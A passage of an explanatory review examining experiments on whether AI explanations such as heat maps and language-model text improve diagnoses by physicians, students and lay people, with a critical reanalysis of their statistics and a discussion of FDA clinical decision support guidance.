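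The need for persuasion may also depend on the reader. In a brain MRI study published in *Radiology* in May 2026, language models helped the least experienced readers most and expert neuroradiologists only marginally, according to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*. The study's preprint, *The Expertise Paradox*, describes 12 readers and 40 complex cases, with diagnoses suggested by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. This study, too, measured only the overall effect of the models' help. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports an experiment on skin disease that did compare kinds of explanation, including text from a language model.

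## Primary care physicians diagnosing skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), compared four kinds of AI support for 153 primary care physicians diagnosing skin disease. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed figures here come from the preprint, and peer review may have changed some of them.

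### Four kinds of support

Each physician looked at 12 photographs of skin and typed in three possible diagnoses for each, with the most likely first. Most photographs showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears up by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of white blood cells that appears in the skin). Xu and colleagues chose these diseases because earlier research had found lower accuracy in diagnosing them on dark skin than on light skin.

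The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of support:

- prediction-only support with a confidence score,
- the same with a Grad-CAM heat map,
- the same with three similar cases,
- or the same with a short text by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4.

One network supplied the diagnoses for all four groups, so the advice did not vary with the kind of explanation, unlike in Spitzer and colleagues' trial. GPT-4V received the network's diagnosis and had to justify it from the photograph, whether it was right or wrong, so the text could not reveal how the network had reached its answer. The prompt also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have made the text sound more confident.

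The physicians saw AI predictions that were right about 79% of the time, but only because the researchers selected the images to produce that figure. In ordinary testing, the network's balanced accuracy was much lower, at 48% on the four main diseases and 14% on 30 other conditions.

Some physicians diagnosed each image alone before they saw the AI's advice, and others saw the advice first. Only the doctor-first group has an unaided score, so the gains from AI are measured in that group. The preprint's confidence intervals and p-values are consistent with a group of about 96 physicians, with 21 to 26 receiving each kind of support.

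The team recruited the physicians, who averaged six years of experience, through clinical networks and online platforms. The preprint's tables include an "under 18" age category, so at least one record must be wrong.

### Did doctors do best without explanations?

Without AI support, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for 11.5% of images and included it among their three diagnoses for 16.1%. They saw only a photograph, whereas in a clinic they could have examined the patient and asked about a tick bite or how long the rash had lasted. With AI support, the two figures rose by an average of 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points across the four kinds of support.

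| | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar cases | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy of the first diagnosis | 25.8 points | 21.6 points | 21.0 points | 17.7 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 16.8 to 34.9 | 12.7 to 30.5 | 11.2 to 30.7 | 9.0 to 26.4 |
| Unaided accuracy compared with the prediction-only group | | +6.0 points | +7.4 points | +7.0 points |
| Final accuracy compared with the prediction-only group | | +1.8 points | +2.6 points | −1.1 points |
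| Gain when any of the three diagnoses counts | 45.0 points | 48.8 points | 43.8 points | 36.9 points |

Xu and colleagues write that the AI's prediction alone helped physicians most. Digital Health Insights wrote that adding explanations "might actually do more harm than good, in some situations".

Chance could easily have produced the difference in the first row of the table, which seems to support this. The gain with text was 8.1 points smaller than with the prediction alone, or about one image in 12, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −20.7 to 4.4 points, which includes zero. (The preprint gives the p-value as 0.205 in one place and 0.268 in another; the first fits the interval.) The gains with heat maps and similar cases were 4 to 5 points smaller than with the prediction alone, and those differences were not significant either.

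Before anyone saw the AI's advice, the prediction-only group was also 6 to 7 points less accurate than the other groups, after adjustment for age, experience and other characteristics. Random assignment of so few doctors can easily produce such a gap. By the end, the four groups were within 4 points of one another, and physicians shown heat maps or similar cases were slightly more accurate than those shown only the prediction. In a randomised trial, researchers can reasonably compare either gains or final scores, but here the two comparisons rank the groups differently.

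It also depends on how they score the answers. When any of the three diagnoses counts, the largest gain came with heat maps. Text still came last, again 8.1 points behind the prediction alone, with an interval of about −22 to 6. (The preprint prints this interval on the wrong line of its table, but it matches the difference exactly.)

The experiment gives no sign that text explanations helped doctors, but it also does not show that they did best without explanations. When the AI was right, physicians with text gained 10.0 points less than those with the prediction alone (p = 0.105), and when it was wrong, they did 2.8 points better (p = 0.649). If these differences were real, text would have made physicians less willing to accept good advice. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists with long explanations accepted slightly more good advice.

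One result strongly favours heat maps. Three dermatologists rated every explanation, and when the AI was right and its explanation was rated good, physicians with heat maps gained 60 points more than physicians with text (p < 0.001). This difference is implausibly large, and its wide interval, from 29 to 91 points, suggests that few heat maps were rated good. A sentence in the preprint's supplement describes the good heat maps as doing worse than similar cases, but the table beside it shows the opposite.

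### Most of the good advice went unused

With AI support, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first for about 33% of images. They would have reached about 79% by copying the AI's answer every time. Even on the images the AI got right, they put the correct diagnosis first only about 39% of the time.

This implies that the physicians relied on the AI far too little. On images where the physician's first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, roughly seven in ten physicians did not move the AI's diagnosis to first place. The rate was 62% among the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study, who had only two grades to choose from.

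The gain was twice as large when any of the three diagnoses counted as when only the first did, so many physicians seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third, below their own. That may be sensible for a doctor who plans further tests. An explanation could still have persuaded many of them to list the AI's suggestion first, but none of the three explanations detectably did so.

### Confidence and accuracy

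Text did better on confidence calibration, which is how closely a doctor's confidence tracks whether the diagnosis is right. A well-calibrated doctor knows when to refer a patient or order a biopsy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.494 for physicians with text and 0.084 for physicians without AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians distrusted the text and so thought harder.

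But this compares AI with explanations to no AI, so the predictions alone may have caused the improvement. Almost all the physicians also did badly on their own, which left little variation in accuracy to correlate with their confidence. Any support that raised some doctors' scores well above others' could have produced a higher correlation between confidence and accuracy.

The correlation may not measure the most useful kind of calibration either. The p-values are consistent with 26 data points with text and 96 without AI, one for each physician in the doctor-first group. If each point is a physician's average, the result means that more confident physicians were more accurate, not that physicians could tell which of their own diagnoses were right. With 26 and 96 data points, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.05, not the 0.018 the preprint reports.

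In their one comparison of text with other kinds of AI support, Xu and colleagues found that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with text on images the AI got wrong (p = 0.010). But each physician saw only two or three such images and usually got all of them wrong.

Average confidence rose by 3.5 points with text and by 1.8 points with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. Physicians shown text had the largest rise in confidence and the smallest gain in accuracy.

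### Little accuracy to lose

On images the AI got wrong, no kind of support changed the physicians' accuracy by more than about 2 points, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted wrong advice, and MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* says they "were not tripped up" by it.

Wrong advice can lower accuracy only where the doctor would otherwise have been right. If the physicians' unaided accuracy on these images was near their average of 11.5%, they would have had about 25 correct answers in total without the AI, or about six for each kind of support. Changing all of them to wrong answers would have lowered accuracy by only 11.5 percentage points.

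If the AI misled a physician into replacing one wrong diagnosis with another, the score would not have changed. Patients might still be worse off if, say, a doctor who had mistaken their eczema for psoriasis then treated them for Lyme disease instead. The preprint gives examples of physicians who followed the AI to a wrong diagnosis, but does not report how often this happened.

The physicians did not follow the AI blindly, since they ignored much of its good advice. Accuracy alone cannot establish whether they were more likely to reject bad advice than good.

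#### Counting "deferential" doctors

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, those who got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. This is a poor measure of deference for the physicians, because a doctor who was right 11.5% of the time and never looked at the AI's advice would still miss all two or three of these images, and count as deferential, about three times in four.

In the preprint, deferential physicians were 19.4 points less accurate before they saw any advice. The measure of deference makes such a gap almost inevitable, because getting at least one of those images right is enough to make a doctor non-deferential, and doctors who diagnose well on their own are more likely to do that. Xu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the doctors who most need help are the easiest to mislead, which may be true.

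### Medical students and lay people

The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0, p = 0.037). Participants who knew more about skin disease or scored higher on a short reasoning test were also less often deferential. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from wrong advice. But students may have misdiagnosed more of the images on their own, which would also have made more of them count as deferential.

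The preprint also reports that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that expertise matters than any comparison with lay people, because both groups had the same images and AI.

After a lesson on the warning signs, the 623 lay people had the much easier task of deciding whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Guessing would have been right half the time, and they reached 69.7% unaided. Naming a disease from a photograph is far harder. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a trial in which people identifying skin conditions from photographs were right 7.9% of the time in the control group and 22.8% with AI.

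The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each lay person saw. Text produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong.

| Change in lay people's accuracy | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar cases | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 points | +9.5 points | +10.9 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong | −14.6 points | −15.3 points | −17.0 points | −21.1 points |
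| All images | +4.8 points | +5.5 points | +6.3 points | +7.7 points |

The gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with text than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035). Text's overall advantage of 2.9 points was not significant (p = 0.102). By the table's figures, lay people would do better with text than with the prediction alone if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time.

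In one example, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V then described how one half of the mole did not match the other. Such asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetric too, and a lay reader cannot know how much weight to give it.

Lay people were also slow to notice poor text explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they gained roughly 10 points more with text than with heat maps or similar cases. According to MIT IMES, they found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

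Xu and colleagues contrast lay people, whom text misled, with physicians, whom it did not. Expertise may explain part of the difference, but the tasks would have produced much of it anyway. The lay group started near 70% and could easily lose 21 points, which was impossible for the physicians, who started near 11%. The lay results are therefore a poor guide to how doctors would respond.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

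A doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first may look only for signs that fit it, so Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Physicians in the doctor-first group answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. Those in the AI-first group answered while seeing the advice, then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen.

The order made no detectable difference to accuracy by the second answer. Doctor-first physicians were 2.0 points less accurate (95% confidence interval for the difference: −9.1 to 5.0 points). Everett and colleagues had also found similar scores for the two orders.

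More physicians counted as deferential when the AI's output came first. With text explanations, the share was 19 percentage points higher, or 12.1 points after adjustment for the physicians' characteristics (p = 0.150). The adjusted difference was about 10 points with heat maps, 9 with similar cases and almost zero with the prediction alone. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the measure of deference has the weakness described earlier.

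Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their findings "clear evidence" that doctors should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The advice may well be sound, but the evidence from physicians is weak. If about 96 of the 153 were in the doctor-first group, only about 14 physicians saw the AI first with each kind of support, and 19 percentage points in a group of that size amounts to fewer than three people.

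## Doctors given wrong AI advice

The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment were so rarely right on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their scores. Doctors who are more accurate to begin with are a better test of whether explanations protect against an AI's errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians advice from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

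### Heat maps from a biased AI

The clinicians were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly can't supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear it of carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians made three assessments per vignette, judging separately how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Accuracy was the share of assessments that were correct.

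According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI, the next six with AI, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heat maps. Because the unaided vignettes came first, practice may have affected the comparison with unaided accuracy. But it should have affected both groups equally, so the difference between them is a fair measure of *E* − *P*.

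University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The trial's registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, also lists models biased on heart failure and COPD. Real systems can learn such biases from their training data. For example, if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, an AI trained on their records may learn to predict a lower risk for women.

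The table shows how accuracy changed from the unaided level, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map | Effect of the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | +1.5 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | +2.3 (−2.7 to 7.2) |

With the standard AI, the heat map itself accounted for 1.5 points of the 4.4-point gain. The abstract gives no confidence interval for those 1.5 points, but the other intervals are wide enough that they could easily be due to chance.

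The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, much more than the standard AI raised it. The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, so most of the added errors were diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have. The loss was 2.3 points smaller when clinicians also saw heat maps, but that difference was not statistically significant, and they were still clearly less accurate than without AI.

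Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the interval is also consistent with a partial benefit. The heat maps could have recovered half the loss or made it slightly worse. The interval does rule out full protection, because 11.3 lies well outside it.

### A warning that clinicians missed

The University of Michigan's article shows one of the heat maps. The model behind it had learned to estimate a patient's age from an X-ray, but the researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The map highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bones lose density with age. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so the highlighted areas could not support the diagnosis. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

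Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant such explanations to be obvious. They expected participants to notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image and to ignore its prediction. Kayser's team called this kind of explanation "revealing", and in their experiment a heat map combined with text did help readers in such cases.

The explanations probably failed partly because many clinicians did not know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of participants were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased. If a heat map highlights the spine, a clinician who trusts the model may assume the spine contains a clue that only the AI can detect. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study also struggled to interpret heat maps, even though they were reading scans in their own field. Jabbour's participants were not radiologists, and they also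 had symptoms and laboratory results to use, so some may have barely looked at the heat map.

The participants were also younger than average for their professions, with a median age of 34, and they answered a web survey with no patient in front of them. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that more training might help, and that text might describe the model's behaviour better than an image. Kayser and colleagues' results give little support for the second idea, since readers with text alone did worst when the AI's suggestions were wrong. A later experiment measured the effect of text across a larger number of decisions.

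### The effect of written reasons on right and wrong advice

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 exam questions, each describing a patient and offering five drugs, one of them correct. The AI, GPT-4o, correctly answered 73.4% of the full bank of 817 questions. The students averaged 61.7% in a preliminary test.

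The comparison group, about half the students chosen at random, saw only GPT-4o's advice. The others also saw a paragraph of medical reasoning explaining it. Within each group, some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each.

For every question, students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct, then did so again after seeing the advice. Under the payment rule, they earned the most, on average, by reporting their true beliefs.

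| Average probability given to the correct drug | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points (4.9 to 7.7) |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points (−8.0 to −1.8) |

Khanna and colleagues call these figures "diagnostic accuracy", but the task was prescribing, and the figures measure how sure students were of the right drug, not how often they chose it. A student who goes from 80% to 90% sure gains 10 points without changing the prescription. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about diagnosis, although it isolates the effect of explanations better than most of the studies with doctors.

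### When the gain outweighs the loss

The accuracy formula gives the overall effect. With an AI that is right 73% of the time,

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points.

Explanations thus raised accuracy overall, despite the harm they did when the AI was wrong. To find the break-even point, set the gain equal to the loss:

*p* × 6.3 = (1 − *p*) × 4.9, so *p* = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) = 4.9 / 11.2 ≈ 0.44.

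If both effects stayed the same, explanations would help on balance with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. This threshold is a rough estimate, which rises to 62% with the smallest gain and largest loss in the confidence intervals and falls to 19% with the largest gain and smallest loss.

Other experiments suggest a higher threshold. Text explanations helped the lay people in Xu and colleagues' study overall only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Kayser and colleagues' text explanations made no significant difference overall with an AI that was right 70% of the time, which puts their threshold near 70%.

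The effects probably also vary, because they depend on whether the student was already right. The next table splits the averages by the student's first answer. The figure before each arrow is for advice alone, and the figure after it is for advice with an explanation.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student's first answer right | 96.2% → 96.8% | 35.7% → 21.3% |
| Student's first answer wrong | 74.6% → 88.4% | 4.9% → 3.6% |

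Nearly all the benefit came from students who had started with the wrong drug and received correct advice, and most of the harm from students who had started with the right drug and received wrong advice. The averages of 6.3 and 4.9 points therefore reflect how often each situation arose. The published figures imply that students started with the right drug in about 60% of the cases the AI got right and 30% of the cases it got wrong.

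A more accurate AI would change those proportions. The additional cases it got right would probably be hard ones, where more doctors start out wrong and an explanation can correct more of them. The effect on the loss is harder to predict. If the AI's remaining errors were on cases that doctors also find hard, explanations could do little harm, because many doctors would have been wrong anyway. If the AI instead failed oddly on easy cases, for example by diagnosing pneumonia from bone density, explanations could lead many doctors to abandon a correct answer. Doctors might also check a better AI less often, and an explanation makes less difference to a doctor who would have accepted the answer without one.

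The effect of explanations also depends on the user. Khanna and colleagues identified a group they call "humble experts", students who knew more and were suitably unsure. Explanations raised this group's accuracy by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. The group's break-even point is 12.4 / 16.0, or about 78%, so explanations from GPT-4o would have slightly lowered the students' accuracy overall. For "overconfident novices", who knew less but felt certain, the gain was about four times the loss, which puts the break-even point at about 20%. These comparisons are exploratory and include only students, not qualified specialists, but they suggest that a break-even point estimated from trainees may be too low for experienced doctors.

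### How much of the over-reliance came from explanations?

The paper's abstract says that students treated AI with explanations as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. Khanna and colleagues inferred this from how far the students changed their minds. If an AI is right with probability *μ* and its errors fall evenly on the four wrong drugs, then by Bayes' rule its recommendation should multiply a student's odds on the recommended drug by 4*μ* / (1 − *μ*).

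If the AI is right 73% of the time, a student who starts at 30% should move to about 82%. A student who moves to 90% is acting as if the AI were right 84% of the time, a figure Khanna and colleagues call the implied accuracy.

| Implied accuracy of the AI | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

When the advice was correct, students who saw explanations treated it as 88.2% accurate, 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy of 73%. Students who saw no explanation already treated it as 10.9 points too accurate, so explanations added only 4.3 points. When the advice was wrong, explanations added 3.4 points.

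Students can be right to give correct advice more weight than the AI's average accuracy would justify, for example when the recommendation reminds them of a relevant fact. In both conditions, students gave correct advice more weight than wrong advice, by 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 points with them. On this measure, explanations did not make students worse at telling good advice from bad.

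Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations did impair this ability, because they made students' beliefs shift more, and this increase was larger for wrong advice than for right advice. But right advice often agrees with what a student already thinks, which leaves less room for a shift. The fall from 14.3% to 9.4% is better evidence of harm.

#### Probabilities

When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if the AI gave probabilities for two drugs and by 3.1 points if it recommended one. Khanna and colleagues had expected probabilities to make students more cautious about wrong advice. They argue that a persuasive explanation turns the AI's stated uncertainty into false confidence.

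The two losses differ by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so the difference may be due to chance. Accuracy could also fall further among students who saw probabilities, because on wrong advice without an explanation they gave the correct drug 18.2% of the time, against 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation. With explanations, they still gave it 11.6% of the time. They may have done better partly because the list named the AI's second choice, which was sometimes correct.

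#### Showing explanations selectively

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is especially confident, or only to less competent users. They estimate that the second policy would be worth $2.59 billion a year worldwide, compared with $1.82 billion for always showing explanations. They calculated these values from the experiment's results and did not test either policy.

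The dollar amounts are doubtful. The paper assumes 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. A 3.3-point improvement would then be worth about $182 billion, a hundred times the published figure. If the published amounts are only missing a constant factor, the policies would rank in the same order. Hospitals would still need to know which doctors were less competent on which cases, and they would need an AI whose confidence tracked its accuracy.

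### The "false hope" argument

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had already argued in 2021, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, that current explanations cannot show whether a single decision, such as one patient's diagnosis, is correct. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, a reply by Joshua Hatherley, Lauritz Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring, sets out this and related criticisms.

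The critics object to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the AI has reached its answer. Most heat maps are of this kind. Such a method only approximates what the AI did. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need that model. In one experiment, explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that the methods can be unstable and inconsistent.

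Even a faithful heat map does not show how the marked area affected the AI's answer. A full account of how the AI reached a diagnosis would still not show that the diagnosis is true. For example, an AI can base its answer on the right part of the lung and still name the wrong disease. Ghassemi and her co-authors stress this difference between explaining an output and justifying it.

*To explain or not to explain?* reports the related view that clinicians care more about whether a system is accurate and validated than about how it works. It also warns that doctors may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

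Jabbour and colleagues' heat map accurately showed that the model was relying on the bones, yet some clinicians still accepted its prediction. Better explanation methods would not solve this problem, because even a faithful explanation helps only if the reader recognises that the model is relying on the wrong thing.

#### Replies to the critics

Hatherley and his co-authors argue that post hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. They point out that human experts also give reasons that do not match the mental process behind their judgements, and other people rely on those reasons. Explanations can also help users predict how an AI's output will change when its input changes. A doctor who can make these predictions has some understanding of the system, even without knowing how it works internally.

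The comparison with human experts has a weakness, because a language model can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. Khanna and colleagues cite research by Thomas Graeber and others on how people explain things to one another, where listeners can tell from hesitation and hedging that the speaker may be wrong. Readers of a language model's explanation may lose that signal.

Hatherley and his colleagues also cite the lung-lesion experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists with heat maps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This suggests that heat maps can sometimes help with individual decisions. The results may differ from Jabbour's because Senoner's participants were specialists reading images in their own field, while Jabbour's were general hospital clinicians.

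To limit over-reliance, the reply recommends "cognitive forcing", such as making doctors wait thirty seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Khanna and colleagues' students recorded a judgement first, which may have helped somewhat, but explanations of wrong advice still led them away from right answers.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* defends another use for explanations. It describes an AI that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables. A closer look at the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The pattern was real, but a hospital could not rely on it because the predictions would go wrong if priests' visiting habits changed.

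This example doesn't contradict Ghassemi and her co-authors, whose argument is about individual patients. Investigators can study a model at length, over many cases, before anyone uses it, while a doctor has only one explanation for one patient. Explanations may therefore be more useful for finding a biased model in advance than for catching its errors in a particular patient.

### What US regulation expects of clinicians

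The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, so the developer may need clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. The FDA explains the exemption in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the new guidance still rests on the same statutory framework.

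Software must meet four criteria to be exempt:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

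The fourth criterion makes explanations legally relevant, but only for software that meets the other three. An AI that reads X-rays, brain scans or photographs of skin remains a regulated device however good its explanations are. The fourth criterion is a condition for avoiding regulation as a device, and the guidance is not binding, so Khanna and colleagues overstate the case when they write that FDA "requires interpretability for medical AI".

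For FDA, the basis for a recommendation also includes more than a heat map or a paragraph of reasoning. It recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, list the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. Much of this information concerns the system's general reliability, which critics of post hoc explanations want doctors to know.

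Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician would probably not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance covered time pressure mainly under the third criterion. The software's level of automation is also a factor in the new guidance.

Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that lack of time is not the only obstacle. Their participants were answering a survey, with no patient waiting, and many still followed a model whose heat map highlighted the wrong part of the body. The model analysed X-rays, so it would not qualify for the exemption. But the exemption relies on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is bad, and the trial showed no clear sign that they did.

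Khanna and colleagues' experiment is closer to the kind of software that could be exempt, since GPT-4o worked from written symptoms and test results. Its explanations raised average accuracy, which is a reason to provide them. But they also made wrong recommendations more persuasive, so they failed at the purpose the law gives them, which is to guard against reliance on the software. The students were not yet qualified, though, and licensed professionals might review a recommendation more critically.

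Neither experiment tested everything that the FDA recommends. A clinician who reads that a model performed poorly in patients over 80 might be more suspicious of its pneumonia diagnosis than one who sees only a heat map, but it is unknown whether this would work.

Under the third criterion, FDA accepts a prioritised list of options as support for a doctor's judgement, although radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study relied too heavily on ranked lists. In its new guidance, FDA also says it does not intend to enforce its device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Doctors using such software will see no alternative to compare with the AI's choice, so catching an error will depend even more on how well they can judge the reasons it gives.

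## Explanations in working clinics

The clinicians and students in the experiments so far worked through prepared cases in a few sittings, using software most of them would never use again. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic AI may use it for years, on patients its doctors have met. Three studies come closer to this. In two, professionals tested AI on recordings from past patients, and in the third, specialists saw an AI's predictions for infants they had just examined. None of the three was a trial that varied explanations in live patient care.

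### Scoring a night's sleep

People with a suspected sleep disorder may spend a night with sensors recording their brain waves, breathing, pulse and muscle activity. A trained scorer then marks every arousal, a brief disruption of sleep that shows in the brain waves. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. Scoring is slow, and scorers often disagree.

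*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to eight professional scorers with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. The recordings came from a German hospital, and the scorers mostly worked from home. They scored each recording only up to 1 a.m., which covered about three hours of sleep.

The AI suggested stretches where an arousal probably began, and the scorers could accept them or add their own marks. Kraft's team had tuned the AI to miss few arousals, so it also raised many false alarms.

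The opaque version showed only the suggestions. The transparent version also showed

- the AI's confidence at every moment, with the threshold for making a suggestion,
- the most likely starting point of each arousal,
- a plot of the signals and moments that had most influenced the suggestion,
- and a chart of the signals that mattered most overall.

The confidence display appeared only with the explanations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. The scorers rated the display about as helpful as the plots (8.5 and 8.4 out of 10).

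The timing of the help also varied. In two sessions the scorers saw the AI's suggestions from the start, and in the other two they marked the recording alone and then used the AI to check their work. Every scorer completed all four combinations in random order.

### Accurate by whose standard?

Kraft and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score. If *P* is the share of a scorer's marks that are real arousals and *R* is the share of real arousals that the scorer marked, then

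F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Kraft's team used two standards to decide which arousals were real. One was the hospital's original scoring, which the AI had learned from. The other was a consensus of the hospital's scoring and the eight scorers' unaided marks. The table covers the two recordings that the scorers first marked alone.

| F1 score | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
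|---|---|---|---|
| Against the hospital's scoring | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Against the consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The AI brought the scorers closer to the hospital's way of scoring but did not make them more accurate when measured against the consensus. With the AI, they found more of the consensus arousals (84% instead of 69%), but a smaller share of their marks was correct (44% instead of 51%). The consensus may be slightly biased against the AI, since it came largely from the scorers' own unaided marks.

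### What the transparent version added

According to the paper's abstract, transparent help improved performance by about 30% over opaque help when scorers used the AI as a check. The scores against the hospital's standard show that this was not a 30% rise in accuracy.

| | From the start, opaque | From the start, transparent | As a check, opaque | As a check, transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers with AI | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
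| AI alone | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| First row divided by second | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

All scorers worked on the same recording within a condition, but each condition used a different one, and the AI happened to do worse on the two recordings with transparent help. Kraft and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the scorers' result by the AI's. The 30% is the difference between two of the resulting ratios, 0.69 and 0.90, and about half of it comes from the AI's lower score. Without the division, scorers with transparent help scored 0.07 higher than those with non-transparent help when they used it as a check, and 0.04 lower when they had it from the start. Averaged over both timings, the scores were about 0.57 with transparent help and 0.55 with non-transparent help.

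The correction would be fair if a scorer's result fell in proportion to the AI's. That proportionality is doubtful when the scorer has already marked the whole recording alone. Kraft and colleagues warn that a high ratio means only that the scorers stayed close to the AI's proposals, perhaps out of trust or compliance. The significance tests also can't separate the effect of transparency from the effect of the recording, because each condition used only one recording.

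A better comparison is how much each scorer improved on the same recording after seeing the AI's suggestions. Kraft's team report this for the total number of arousals. The average error fell from 35 arousals to 21 with transparent help, and from 31 to 27 with opaque help. The scorers' totals also became more alike with transparent help, while their similarity hardly changed with opaque help. These results favour transparency, but the improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant with either form of help.

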